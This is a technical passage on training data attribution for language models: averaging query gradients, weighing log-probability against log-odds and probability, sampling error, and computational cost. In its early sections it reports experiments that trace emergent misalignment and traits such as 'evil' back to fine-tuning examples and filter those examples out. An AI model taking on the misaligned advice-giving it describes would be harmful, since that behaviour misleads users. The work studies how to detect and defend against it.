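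"Averaging Query Gradients to Attribute a Behavior Rate to Training Data" tests the scores by removing 20% of the career examples and retraining the model. It repeats each experiment 12 times, with four sets of starting parameters and three orderings of the data.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
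| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Sampling noise in the completions can't explain these differences. Each run has 440 completions, so the standard error of a 45% rate is at most 2.4 percentage points for one run and 0.7 for the average of 12 runs. Differences between training runs add some uncertainty.

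EK-FAC did slightly better than cosine similarity on all three datasets. Ranking by the length of the training examples or by their loss had little or no predictive value.

The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a separate model on each. Training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, while the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rates in between mostly followed the ranking.

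However, the effects of the examples aren't additive. Fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate by at least 40 points, so if all the examples contributed equally, removing a random 20% should have lowered it by about 8 points, but the rate barely changed. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking examples than for predicting how far the rate will fall when some are removed.

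Some of the influential examples may also teach the task better. After training on the least influential 20% of the data, the model gave bad advice on the original topic slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% when trained on the full dataset. So part of the difference in broad misalignment reflects how well the model learned to give bad advice on that topic.

It is unclear what makes an example influential. One of the highest-ranked examples tells a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to spend six months watching home renovation shows. One of the lowest-ranked recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Paulo and colleagues found that influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong. But when they chose training data by a judge's ratings of such qualities, misalignment changed less than when they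 chose it by influence scores.

In another experiment, half the training examples contained good advice. WildGuard separated the good from the bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one.) EK-FAC's AUC was only 0.917, but removing its top-ranked examples reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's. EK-FAC's ranking evidently contains information about the effects of training that a harmfulness label doesn't.

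The results may not extend to other behaviors. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes tests of many attribution methods, including EK-FAC, on behaviors such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviors, no method did better than removing data at random. In a test that mixed emergent-misalignment data with harmless data, a language-model judge that rated the training examples outperformed every other method. Paulo and colleagues' experiments may be an easier case, because the fine-tuning data was the main cause of the behavior. When many different documents contribute to a behavior, removing a tenth of them may not be enough to change it.

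### A mean score is not a rate

Paulo and colleagues reported the share of completions that scored below 3, but their query weighted completions by score. Such a query attributes the mean score, by the policy-gradient identity. A training example that lowers many scores from 9 to 6 changes the mean a lot without making any completion count as misaligned, while one that lowers scores from 3.5 to 2.5 changes the mean only a little but raises the share below 3 a lot.

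The difference can change the sign of a completion's weight. Suppose a prompt has four completions with scores of 2, 4, 9 and 9, so their mean is 6. Low scores indicate misalignment, so each weight in the table is the mean minus the score.

| Score | Weight for the mean score | Verdict (score below 3) | Weight for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 9 | −3 | 0 | −0.25 |
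| 9 | −3 | 0 | −0.25 |

The completion with a score of 4 counts toward misalignment in one query and against it in the other. To attribute the rate, one should convert each score into a verdict of 0 or 1 before subtracting the prompt's mean. This requires no extra completions or judge calls.

Still, using the scores has the advantage that even a prompt with no answers below 3 can contribute to the query. Ten answers to the same prompt will rarely have identical scores, because Paulo and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so scores can be fractions. Choosing scores over verdicts probably mattered little in these experiments. Paulo and colleagues report qualitatively the same results with a slightly different threshold, or when they measured misalignment by the average score, but they did not report results for a query built from verdicts.

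### Sampling error in the mean query gradient

The averaging identity is exact for the sampled completions, but another set of prompts and completions would give a somewhat different mean gradient. Influence scores are linear in the query gradient, so one can work out this sampling error separately for each training example's score.

Suppose there are K prompts, chosen at random from a larger set of possible prompts, with G completions each. Let τ be the standard deviation, across prompts, of the example's true score on each prompt. Let σ be the standard deviation of the contributions that single completions make to the score on one prompt. The standard error of the average score is then approximately

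√(τ²/K + σ²/(KG)).

The first term comes from the choice of prompts, and the second from the random sampling of completions. Adding prompts reduces both terms, but adding completions per prompt reduces only the second. The table shows the standard error for the illustrative values τ = 1 and σ = 3.

| Prompts | Completions per prompt | Total completions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 10 | 440 | 0.21 |
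| 88 | 5 | 440 | 0.18 |
| 44 | 20 | 880 | 0.18 |
| 88 | 10 | 880 | 0.15 |
| 44 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.15 |

For a fixed total number of completions, using more prompts with fewer completions each is usually better. Each prompt needs at least two completions, or there is no mean to subtract. With very few completions per prompt, the mean is noisy, which adds an error that the formula leaves out.

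The first term disappears if the only goal is to explain the behavior on these 44 prompts. It matters when the prompts represent a broader kind of behavior, as they do in most studies of misalignment.

The scores for all training examples use the same query gradient, so their errors are not independent. If the sampled completions happen to overrepresent some style of writing, the training examples in that style all move up or down the ranking together. A cluster of similar examples at the top of the list is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

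A simple check is to split the prompts into two random halves, compute one mean query gradient for each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is r, the expected correlation between scores from two full-sized sets of prompts is about 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.8 between the halves implies about 0.89 between full-sized sets. The check requires only two queries, however many prompts there are.

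Paulo and colleagues provide some evidence that 44 prompts were enough for their purposes. They built queries from 22, 36 or all 44 prompts, trained models on each tenth of the resulting rankings, and measured misalignment on all 44. The results were very similar for all three queries. By the formula, halving the prompts raises the standard error by about 41%, so sampling error probably wasn't the main limit on accuracy. But dividing the ranking into tenths is a coarse test, because examples can change places within a tenth without affecting the result.

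The experiment with 22 prompts also addresses a concern about using the same prompts for the query and the evaluation. Half of the evaluation prompts were not used in the query, and the scores worked about as well. A query built from one of the three kinds of prompts also predicted misalignment on the other two, though matching the kinds worked slightly better.

Randomness in training is another source of error. When Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with different random seeds, the influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the rank correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for the career and education advice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cautions that the sizes of influence scores from different checkpoints aren't directly comparable, because each set describes small changes to a different model. In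 the retraining experiments, scores usually worked best on the model that produced them.

### Concept Influence: measuring an activation instead of a verdict

*Concept Influence* avoids the missing gradient by measuring something inside the model. Earlier research found directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. If v is such a direction and a(x) is the activation vector in one layer for input x, the measurement function is

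f(θ) = vᵀa(x).

This is differentiable, so it needs no policy gradient. Its gradient is Jᵀv, where J contains the derivative of each activation with respect to each parameter. J depends on the input x, so Concept Influence still needs test inputs, even though it no longer measures the model's output. With several inputs, the averaging identity applies as usual.

The researchers had the fine-tuned model answer a set of prompts, ranked the answers by a judge's score for how strongly they showed the trait, and averaged the gradients of the top few. Using the top five instead of only the top one made little difference.

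The emergent misalignment experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each mixing harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones: biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong solutions to math problems. The examples with the highest or lowest scores were then removed, and the model was trained again. For the "evil" trait, removing examples based on Concept Influence scores changed the model's behavior more than using scores from standard influence functions on all four datasets.

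The standard influence functions in the comparison averaged the gradients of the answers that most strongly showed the trait, without subtracting those of ordinary answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the method is better than a contrastive query like the one Paulo and colleagues used. As in the experiments with grammatical sentences, a query without a contrast also picks up incidental features of the text. In one case, a model's advice on violent revenge mentioned identity checks and speech laws, and the training data that scored highest with standard influence functions was mostly about legal terms, taxes and cooking.

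The two approaches also measure different things. The average of vᵀa(x) measures the strength of an internal signal, not the rate of misaligned answers. A training example can strengthen the signal without changing any answer, or change answers in ways the direction v doesn't capture. On three of the four datasets, scores from Concept Influence and standard influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45.

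Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to compute for 1,000 training examples, about as long as standard influence functions (1,161 seconds). The researchers show that two much faster methods approximate it. Projection Difference takes the activations for a training response, subtracts those for the model's own response to the same prompt, and projects the result onto v. It took 142 seconds. Vector Filter skips the subtraction and projects the training response's activations onto v, which took 57 seconds. Neither method uses test prompts, so there are no query gradients to average.

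These shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the behavior under study. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of real conversations, training on all the data raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. But on the dataset of wrong math solutions, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, which look nothing like the "evil" answers they lead to.

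## Whether to average log-probabilities, log-odds or probabilities

A query built from a judge's verdicts measures the probability of a behavior. Grosse and colleagues measured the log-probability of a completion, and TRAK and DsDm use log-odds. For a single outcome on a single prompt, all three give the same ranking of training examples. They rise and fall together, so their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Davis and Recht note that the same is true of reinforcement learning when there is only one question.

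With many prompts, those with longer gradients count for more in the average. In reinforcement learning, the choice of quantity may not matter in the end, since a flexible enough model would put all its probability on correct answers whichever quantity one maximizes. Attribution computes the gradient once, at a fixed model, so the choice still matters.

### The weight on each prompt

Let p be the probability of the behavior on one prompt, and let g be the gradient of its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). By the chain rule,

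∇log p = (1 − p) g and ∇p = p(1 − p) g.

Averaging any of the three gradients therefore means averaging the log-odds gradients with different weights. The table shows the weights for three prompts, with each prompt's share of the total in brackets.

| Behavior probability | Weight under log-probability | Weight under log-odds | Weight under probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 (66.0%) | 1 (33.3%) | 0.0099 (3.7%) |
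| 0.5 | 0.5 (33.3%) | 1 (33.3%) | 0.25 (92.7%) |
| 0.99 | 0.01 (0.7%) | 1 (33.3%) | 0.0099 (3.7%) |

These are shares of the weight. A prompt's actual contribution also depends on the length of its log-odds gradient.

Log-probability acts like log-odds when the behavior is rare, because 1 − p is then close to 1. It acts like probability when the behavior is nearly certain, because p(1 − p) is then close to 1 − p.

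The weights can completely change a ranking. Suppose three training examples each affect only one prompt. X has a log-odds score of 3 on the first prompt, Y has 1 on the second, and Z has 4 on the third.

| Training example | Mean log-probability score | Mean log-odds score | Mean probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Y | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.0833 |
| Z | 0.0133 | 1.333 | 0.0132 |

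X comes first under log-probability, Z under log-odds, and Y under probability.

### Geometric and arithmetic means

The mean log-probability is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities. For the three prompts, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.17. The behavior rate is the arithmetic mean, which is 0.5.

The geometric mean depends most on prompts where the behavior is rare. Doubling the first prompt's probability to 0.02 raises the geometric mean from 0.17 to 0.21, but raises the rate by only a third of a percentage point. Changes in the rate come mostly from prompts where the probability is near 0.5. Raising the second prompt's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 3.3 points to the rate, but raises the geometric mean only from 0.17 to 0.18.

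The mean log-odds is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p). Here the odds are 1/99, 1 and 99, so their geometric mean is 1.

Averaging log-probabilities also weights prompts differently for a behavior than for its absence. With log-odds or probabilities, switching the query from harmful to harmless answers only reverses the sign of every score. With log-probabilities, it also changes each prompt's weight from 1 − p to p. The first prompt, where harmful answers are rare, has 66% of the weight in a query about harmful answers and 0.7% in a query about harmless ones. The examples that most raise the mean log-probability of harmful answers may therefore not be the ones that most lower the mean log-probability of harmless answers.

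### Long completions favor log-probability

A language model's training loss is the negative log-probability of the text, so a log-probability query applies the same measure to the test completions as training applies to the data. Log-probabilities also add up over tokens, which makes them practical for long texts.

Probabilities are not practical for long completions. If a completion has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the completion's probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round both this probability and its gradient to zero. Even with enough precision, an average of probabilities would be useless, because a 20-token completion with the same token probabilities would get about 10⁵⁴ times as much weight as the 200-token one.

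When a completion's probability p is close to 0, its log-odds and log-probability have almost the same gradient, because 1 − p is almost 1. DsDm instead sums the log-odds of individual tokens, which multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by 1 / (1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the token's probability. This factor is 100 for a token with a probability of 0.99, so punctuation and word endings that the model predicts confidently count for much more than they do with log-probability.

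The drawback of log-probability is that it gives great weight to changes nobody would notice. Raising a probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ adds as much to the mean log-probability as raising another from 0.05 to 0.5. This matters little when the completions are known correct answers that the model should learn, but more when the prompts come from a safety evaluation and the model almost never misbehaves on most of them.

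Tests with two fixed answers, such as the grammatical pairs in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, can be averaged in all three ways. If the model had to choose between the two sentences in proportion to their probabilities, the log-odds of the grammatical one would be the margin m, and its probability would be σ(m). Averaging the study's loss, −log σ(m), therefore amounts to averaging log-probabilities.

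Averaging log-probabilities gives a pair with a margin of −5 a weight of 0.993, although a small push won't change which sentence the model prefers. Averaging probabilities would give that pair a weight of 0.007 and give the most weight to pairs with margins near zero, which are most likely to change the accuracy. For one phenomenon, the models preferred the grammatical sentence in only 31% of the held-out pairs, so the two queries could differ a lot. The retraining results show that the log-probability query works, but the study did not try the others.

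### Log-odds and saturation

Park and colleagues chose log-odds for TRAK because the method uses a linear approximation of the model's output. Log-odds is exactly linear in the parameters of a logistic regression but not of a neural network, though they cite earlier theoretical and experimental work in which a linear function of the training set predicted log-odds well. They argue that the training loss is too curved to approximate this way. A method that adds up scores can't accurately predict a quantity that doesn't respond roughly linearly to the training data.

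The argument is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't test it. They vary the projection, the number of models and several terms of the formula, but use log-odds throughout.

Log-odds also keeps a usable gradient when the model is confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on the gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts to token probabilities. For a token's log-odds, this gradient always has a length between 1 and √2. For its log-probability, the length is at most √2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. That limit is about 0.0014 when p is 0.999.

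This choice matters when training has made a behavior almost certain. Suppose fine-tuning raises the behavior's probability from 1% to 99.9% on most prompts. Those prompts are the clearest evidence of what the fine-tuning taught. At the final model, averaging log-odds gives them full weight, while averaging log-probabilities or probabilities gives them almost none.

Log-odds can change a lot when the probability barely changes, which can be a weakness. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% changes the log-odds by 2.3, about as much as going from 50% to 91%. A query based on log-odds may therefore rank training examples highly even though they barely change the behavior rate.

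### Probability and large changes

An evaluation reports the fraction of answers that show a behavior. Of the three averages, only the mean probability equals this fraction, so its gradient directly identifies which training examples would raise the reported number if they had slightly more weight. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer another scale, although they expect the best one for reinforcement learning to depend on the task.

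Averaging probabilities may let a few prompts determine most of the result. If 499 prompts have a behavior probability of 0.001 and one has 0.5, that one gets 33% of the weight, compared with 0.1% when averaging log-probabilities. The larger weight is correct for the rate, since half of the expected harmful answers come from that prompt, but it's misleading if the 500 prompts are supposed to represent a general tendency.

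Probability is also a strongly curved function of the log-odds, so its slope predicts large changes poorly. On a prompt with a probability of 0.01, raising the log-odds by 4.6 raises the probability to 0.5, an increase of 49 percentage points. The slope predicts an increase of 4.6 × 0.0099, or about 4.5 points. On a prompt with a probability of 0.5, lowering the log-odds by 4.6 lowers the probability to 0.01, but the slope predicts a fall of 115 points, which would make the probability negative.

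One could predict the change in log-odds for each prompt, convert the results into probabilities, and average those. This might be more accurate for large changes, but the conversion is non-linear, so the method needs separate scores for every prompt.

### One completion or any completion

When a test's only correct answer is a single token, the probability of the completion equals the probability of the behavior. For open-ended behavior, the two can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. A model may give harmful advice 45% of the time, while each particular piece of harmful advice has a probability near 10⁻⁶⁰. Any of the three scales could therefore be used for the behavior, but only log-probability is practical for each completion.

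Sampled completions connect the two. By the policy-gradient identity, ∇p is the average of ∇log π(y) over all completions, counting those without the behavior as zero. Averaging over only the completions that show the behavior divides this by p:

E[∇log π(y) | y shows the behavior] = ∇p / p = ∇log p.

The quantity the query measures depends on how we combine these completions across prompts. Suppose prompt A has a behavior rate of 50% and prompt B has 5%, and let a and b be the average gradients of their completions that show the behavior.

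One way is to sample until each prompt has the same number of such completions, say five. The average over all ten is (a + b)/2, the gradient of the mean log rate. Another is to sample 100 completions for each prompt and pool every one that shows the behavior. This yields about 50 from A and 5 from B. Adding their gradients and dividing by the 200 samples gives

(50a + 5b) / 200 = (0.5a + 0.05b) / 2,

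which is the gradient of the mean rate. Dividing by 55, the number of completions in the pool, would only rescale it.

A choice such as keeping at most five harmful answers per prompt for balance can therefore replace one measurement with the other. Equal numbers also require many samples when a behavior is rare. At a rate of 0.1%, finding five harmful answers takes about 5,000 samples.

A common compromise is to sample a fixed number G of completions per prompt, average the gradients of those that show the behavior, and then average over prompts. A formula from Davis and Recht implies that this gives each prompt's ∇log p a weight of

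1 − (1 − p)ᴳ,

the chance of finding the behavior at least once. With ten samples, the weight is 0.999 at a rate of 50%, 0.40 at 5% and 0.10 at 1%. With one sample it is p, which gives the gradient of the rate. So the query moves from the rate toward the log rate as G grows. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in training. When one divides by all the samples, drawing more of them only reduces noise, but when one divides by the successful ones, drawing more also changes the objective.

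The gradient of the log-odds is the average gradient over the completions that show the behavior minus the average over those that don't. In the earlier example with three misaligned completions out of ten, the averages were (5, 2) and (−1, 2), so the log-odds gradient is (6, 0). The query gradient for the rate was this multiplied by p(1 − p) = 0.21, or (1.26, 0).

Averaging only the misaligned completions would give (5, 2) for the log rate. Subtracting the mean verdict and then dividing by the rate gives (4.2, 0). An experiment in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests that this subtraction matters. Training on the average of successful completions did significantly worse than the other algorithms tested. One of those algorithms also divided by the success rate, but it used an estimate based on comparing each completion with the others.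 The poor result may come from noise rather than from favoring rare successes.

### Length normalization

Many programs divide a completion's log-probability by its number of tokens, T. For a fixed completion, this only scales its query gradient by 1/T. The query then measures the average log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Dividing by the number of tokens, T, removes the effect of length if the token gradients all point the same way, because their sum then grows in proportion to T. If they are at right angles to each other, the sum grows only with √T, so dividing by T makes long completions count for less than short ones. In that case, a 200-token answer's gradient would be about 4.5 times as large as a 10-token answer's before the division and about a quarter as large afterward. LESS found something closer to this second case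 in training responses, where longer responses had smaller average gradients.

Ruis and colleagues divided by the completion's information content instead, which accounts for how predictable its tokens are. Another solution is to choose questions with answers of equal length. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) scores only the final answer, chosen from 31 possible ones, and averages its log-probability over 31 queries. Any reasoning the model writes before the answer then adds nothing to the sum.

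For sampled completions, however, dividing by length biases the query, as it does in GRPO, because a 200-token harmful answer and a 10-token one each count once in the behavior rate. The long answer may still have a larger gradient, but that is part of the correct result.

### What the experiments show

No study seems to have built averaged queries from all three quantities, used them to attribute a language model's behavior to its training data, and checked the results by retraining. The available evidence is indirect.

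Engstrom and colleagues judged the models trained on DsDm's selections by the mean log-probability of the correct answers, and they reached similar conclusions using accuracy. Log-odds queries had chosen the data in both cases, so these results show that the improvement carried over to log-probability and accuracy, but not which scale makes the best query.

Yu and colleagues tested log-odds for the training gradients. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it, and then tried to find those documents. Switching from log-probability to log-odds moved one such document from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. The trained model often predicts the tokens that state a fact with confidence, so they contribute little to the ordinary log-probability gradient.

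They then repeated Park and colleagues' test of removing the top-scoring passages for a set of facts and retraining the model. With TRAK, the largest drop in accuracy increased from 8% to 40%. This conflicts with Park and colleagues' result on photographs, where leaving out the factor 1 − p for the training examples lowered the LDS. Among other differences between the two tests, the LDS depends on scores for the whole training set, whereas the removal test depends only on the top of the ranking.

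Yu and colleagues used log-odds for the query in every condition, with one-token answers and a separate ranking for each query. Their results support the concern about saturation but don't directly show how to weight prompts in an average.

Two studies compare similar scales for other kinds of attribution. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes a given output to words in the prompt. Rankings based on the logit, the log-probability and the probability agreed only moderately, with rank correlations from 0.47 to 0.62. The method averages gradients at many points between a blank input and the real one. The output token's probability changes between these points, so the scales weight them differently, much as they weight prompts differently. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) traces outputs to a model's internal representations and weights. It compares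 the difference between two answers' logits, which is the log-odds of a two-way choice, with the usual log-probability loss and a smooth version of accuracy. The logit difference generally worked best.

The most surprising evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) wanted to attribute the log-probability of a generated image. Because this is hard to compute, they considered substitutes, including the training loss on the image and the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-probability.

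The gradient of the training loss predicted how the ELBO changes after retraining better than the ELBO's own gradient did, with an LDS of 15.4% against 10.4% on CIFAR-10 and 27.1% against 13.6% on a two-class subset. Apart from a constant factor, the two gradients are sums of the same terms, one for each noise level, with different weights. The training loss's weights gave better predictions even though the ELBO's weights are the correct ones for this quantity. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the gradient of the loss at a high noise level often predicted changes in the loss at a lower level well, and sometimes better than the lower level's own gradient did.

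These experiments used one image per query, so the result may not apply to averages over prompts. Still, it's a reason not to assume that the gradient of the behavior rate best predicts that rate. A language-model version of the test would build three mean queries from the same prompts, remove the top-scoring training examples for each query, and compare the behavior rates after retraining.

### A rule for choosing

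Probabilities are the right quantity to average when explaining a reported behavior rate. This means sampling the same number of completions for every prompt, subtracting the prompt's mean verdict from each completion's verdict, and not dividing by the prompt's success rate, its standard deviation or the length of the completion. For fixed completions of more than a few tokens, log-probability is the right choice, divided by length only if long answers would otherwise dominate the short ones. Log-odds is better for short answers when training has pushed the probabilities for many prompts close to 0 or 1 and the goal is to find what taught the behavior.

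Computing the weights first helps show whether the choice of scale matters. If every prompt has a behavior probability between 0.2 and 0.8, the weights under probability range only from 0.16 to 0.25, so probability and log-odds should give similar rankings, but the weights under log-probability would vary by a factor of four. If a few prompts have most of the weight, the ranking mainly describes those prompts, and a second query on another scale will show how much the top of the list depends on them.

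## What averaging saves in computation, memory and storage

Running a second query, on another scale or another set of prompts, is practical only if each query needs little computation, memory and storage. Averaging reduces these needs by a factor of hundreds for some steps of attribution and leaves other steps unchanged, so the total saving depends on which step of the method needs the most.

### The cost of each step

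Let Q be the number of prompts, N the number of training sequences and P the number of parameters in the model.

| Step | Separate queries | One mean query |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes for query gradients | Q | Q |
| IHVPs | Q | 1 |
| Training gradients | N | N |
| Dot products | NQ | N |
| Numbers stored for the queries | QP | P |

Every prompt still needs its own backward pass, the computation that produces its gradient. But the program can add each gradient to a running total and then discard it, as it does with batches in ordinary training.

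The row for training gradients applies to a program that compares each gradient with all the queries before discarding it. A program that handled the queries one at a time would compute NQ training gradients, and averaging would then reduce almost all of the computation by a factor of Q.

This example uses a model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 prompts and 1 million training sequences of 512 tokens. Computing a gradient takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 3,072P for one sequence, where P is the number of parameters. A dot product takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2P. The table assumes that each prompt with its completion is also 512 tokens long, and leaves out the IHVPs, whose operation count depends on the method.

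| | 1,000 separate queries | One mean query |
|---|---|---|
| Query gradients | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Training gradients | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| Dot products | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Query storage at 16 bits per number | 14 TB | 14 GB |

Averaging removes about 39% of these operations, but with 100 prompts it would remove only 6%. The dot products take as much computation as the training gradients only when there are about 1,500 prompts.

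The difference in memory matters more. A GPU with 80 GB of memory holds at most five 14 GB gradients, so 1,000 would fill 200 GPUs. Processing them five at a time on one GPU would take 200 passes over the training data, each recomputing the million training gradients. Saving those gradients to disk doesn't help because loading a gradient takes longer than recomputing it, as Grosse and colleagues point out. For example, a GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second computes one of these gradients in about 0.05 seconds, while a disk that reads 7 GB per second takes 2 seconds to load it.

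Query batching avoids the repeated passes by compressing the queries, and it adds little compute. For the roughly 80 main questions that Ruis and colleagues scored together, full-size dot products would add only about 5% to the compute needed for 512-token training gradients. Averaging would have saved them memory and made compression unnecessary, but it would have saved hardly any time.

The gradient of a short prompt can also be stored exactly in less space. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that can store a gradient as its factors, the input activations and output gradients for each token, without multiplying them out. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, the factors for a 50-token prompt take a sixtieth of the space of the full gradient, so up to about 60 such prompts would fit in the space of one full mean gradient. But a dot product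 between factors compares every token of the prompt with every token of the training sequence, which here takes about nine times as many operations as a dot product between full gradients. The EK-FAC correction also raises the rank of a query gradient, so the IHVPs can't be stored in this compact form.

### IHVPs with EK-FAC and with iterative solvers

With EK-FAC, computing fewer IHVPs usually saves only a small share of the computation. For a layer of the size above, which is typical of a 7-billion-parameter model, the rotations take about 60,000 operations per weight, the same as 20 training gradients. A thousand IHVPs then take as much computation as 20,000 training gradients, or 2% of a pass over a million sequences. With a small fine-tuning set of 10,000 sequences, though, the IHVPs would take twice as much computation as the training gradients, so the saving would matter.

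EK-FAC's own matrices take up about four times as much space as the layer's weights, however many queries there are. Averaging doesn't reduce this.

Iterative solvers don't store an approximation of the curvature matrix. They start from the query gradient q and improve an estimate of the IHVP step by step. LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang used, repeats

rⱼ = q + (I − αH) rⱼ₋₁, starting from r₀ = q,

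where H includes the damping and α is a small step size. The estimate αrⱼ approaches H⁻¹q. Each step needs only the product of H with a vector, which a program can compute without ever writing out H.

For the two-parameter model with H = diag(4, 1), the mean query gradient was (2, 1) and its IHVP was (0.5, 1). With α = 0.2, ten steps of LiSSA give about (0.5, 0.914). The component in the steep direction has converged, but the component in the flat direction is still 9% too small. The flatter a direction is relative to the steepest, the longer its component takes to converge. If its curvature is a thousandth of the maximum, reducing the error to 1% takes about 4,600 steps.

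Zhu and Cangelosi note that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Suppose it takes 5,000 steps, each using one training sequence. Separate IHVPs for 1,000 prompts would then require at least as much computation as 5 million training gradients, five times as many as in one pass over the million training sequences. Averaging the prompts' gradients first leaves a single IHVP, which requires at least as much computation as 5,000 training gradients, or 0.5% of that pass.

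LiSSA also preserves the averaging identity when it stops early, if it uses the same number of steps and the same training batches for every query, because each step is then a fixed linear operation on q. Conjugate gradient is another common solver, but its step lengths depend on the query. If it stops early, the average of 1,000 separate solutions will generally differ from the solution for the mean gradient, though both approach the same answer as the solver converges.

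*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. It first uses EK-FAC to even out the curvature between directions, which reduces the number of steps the iterative solver needs to hundreds. With suitable settings, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. These corrections matter because Wang and colleagues found that accurate influence scores depend on the flat directions, which an unfinished solver underestimates. For a convolutional image model, an ensemble using ASTRA reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

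All the queries can share the EK-FAC matrices, but each needs its own run of the solver. At 300 steps per query, 1,000 prompts would take 300,000 steps, while a mean query would take 300. Averaging can therefore save time or free up computation for a more accurate method.

### Streaming the data or storing its gradients

Bergson handles mean queries in two steps. In Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing*, the "reduce" command computes the query gradients and keeps only their mean. The "score" command then computes each training gradient, takes its dot product with the mean, and discards the gradient. Bergson's *Gradient Collection* describes the same first step as an averaging option of the "build" command. The scores for a million training sequences take up about 4 MB.

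The alternative is a gradient store, which normally holds compressed gradients because a million full ones from the 7-billion-parameter model would take 14,000 TB. Random projection can reduce the gradient of each weight matrix to 1,024 numbers, the size Quirke and colleagues used for TrackStar. A model with 224 weight matrices, a common number at this scale, would then need about 0.46 MB per sequence, or 0.46 TB for a million sequences.

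Streaming uses fewer resources for a single query and needs no compression. However, it needs a new pass over the training data whenever the researcher changes the prompts, whereas a store needs only one.

Averaging saves almost nothing when the stored gradients are compressed. A thousand compressed queries take up less than 0.5 GB, and comparing them with a million stored gradients takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, or roughly a second on the GPU in the earlier example if the data is already in memory. The full table of a billion scores takes 4 GB. With compressed gradients, it is therefore usually better to keep the prompts separate and average the scores afterward, but when streaming full gradients, it is better to average the queries first.

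An exception is approximate nearest-neighbor search, which Bergson supports for large stores. It finds the best matches for a query without comparing the query with every stored gradient. Running 1,000 separate searches would return each prompt's top matches but could miss a document that moderately affects all the prompts. A search with the mean query looks for such documents directly.

Bergson can also store gradients during training, which adds about 17% to the running time. Each gradient is then computed from the parameters at that point in training, so the scores no longer follow the influence formula for the final model.

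### When the order of Adam scaling matters

The instructions for the "reduce" command require Adam scaling before averaging, although the order makes no difference when the record of squared gradients is fixed.

The order of scaling and random projection matters. Suppose scaling divides the gradients of two parameters by 2 and 1, and the projection adds the two coordinates. Scaling turns the gradients (4, 0) and (0, 2) into (2, 0) and (0, 2), which both project to 2. Projecting first gives 4 and 2. The first would then need to be divided by 2 and the second by 1, so no single divisor can correct every mean of projected gradients.

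It also matters when the scaling includes the gradient's own square. The version that Liu and colleagues describe for methods such as LESS updates Adam's record with each example before dividing by it:

v⁽ⁱ⁾ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)(gradient of example i)².

The divisor then differs for every example, so the operation is non-linear. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, a gradient coordinate three times its typical size changes the divisor by less than half a percent, but one 100 times its typical size more than triples it. LESS applies this scaling only to training gradients. The identity would no longer hold if the query gradients were scaled this way too.

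According to the documentation, users must apply Adam scaling to both the query and training gradients. For dot products between full gradients, dividing each entry of the mean query gradient by the square of its Adam divisor gives the same scores without scaling the training gradients. With a million training gradients, this replaces a million full-gradient divisions with one.

### MAGIC: one backward pass through training

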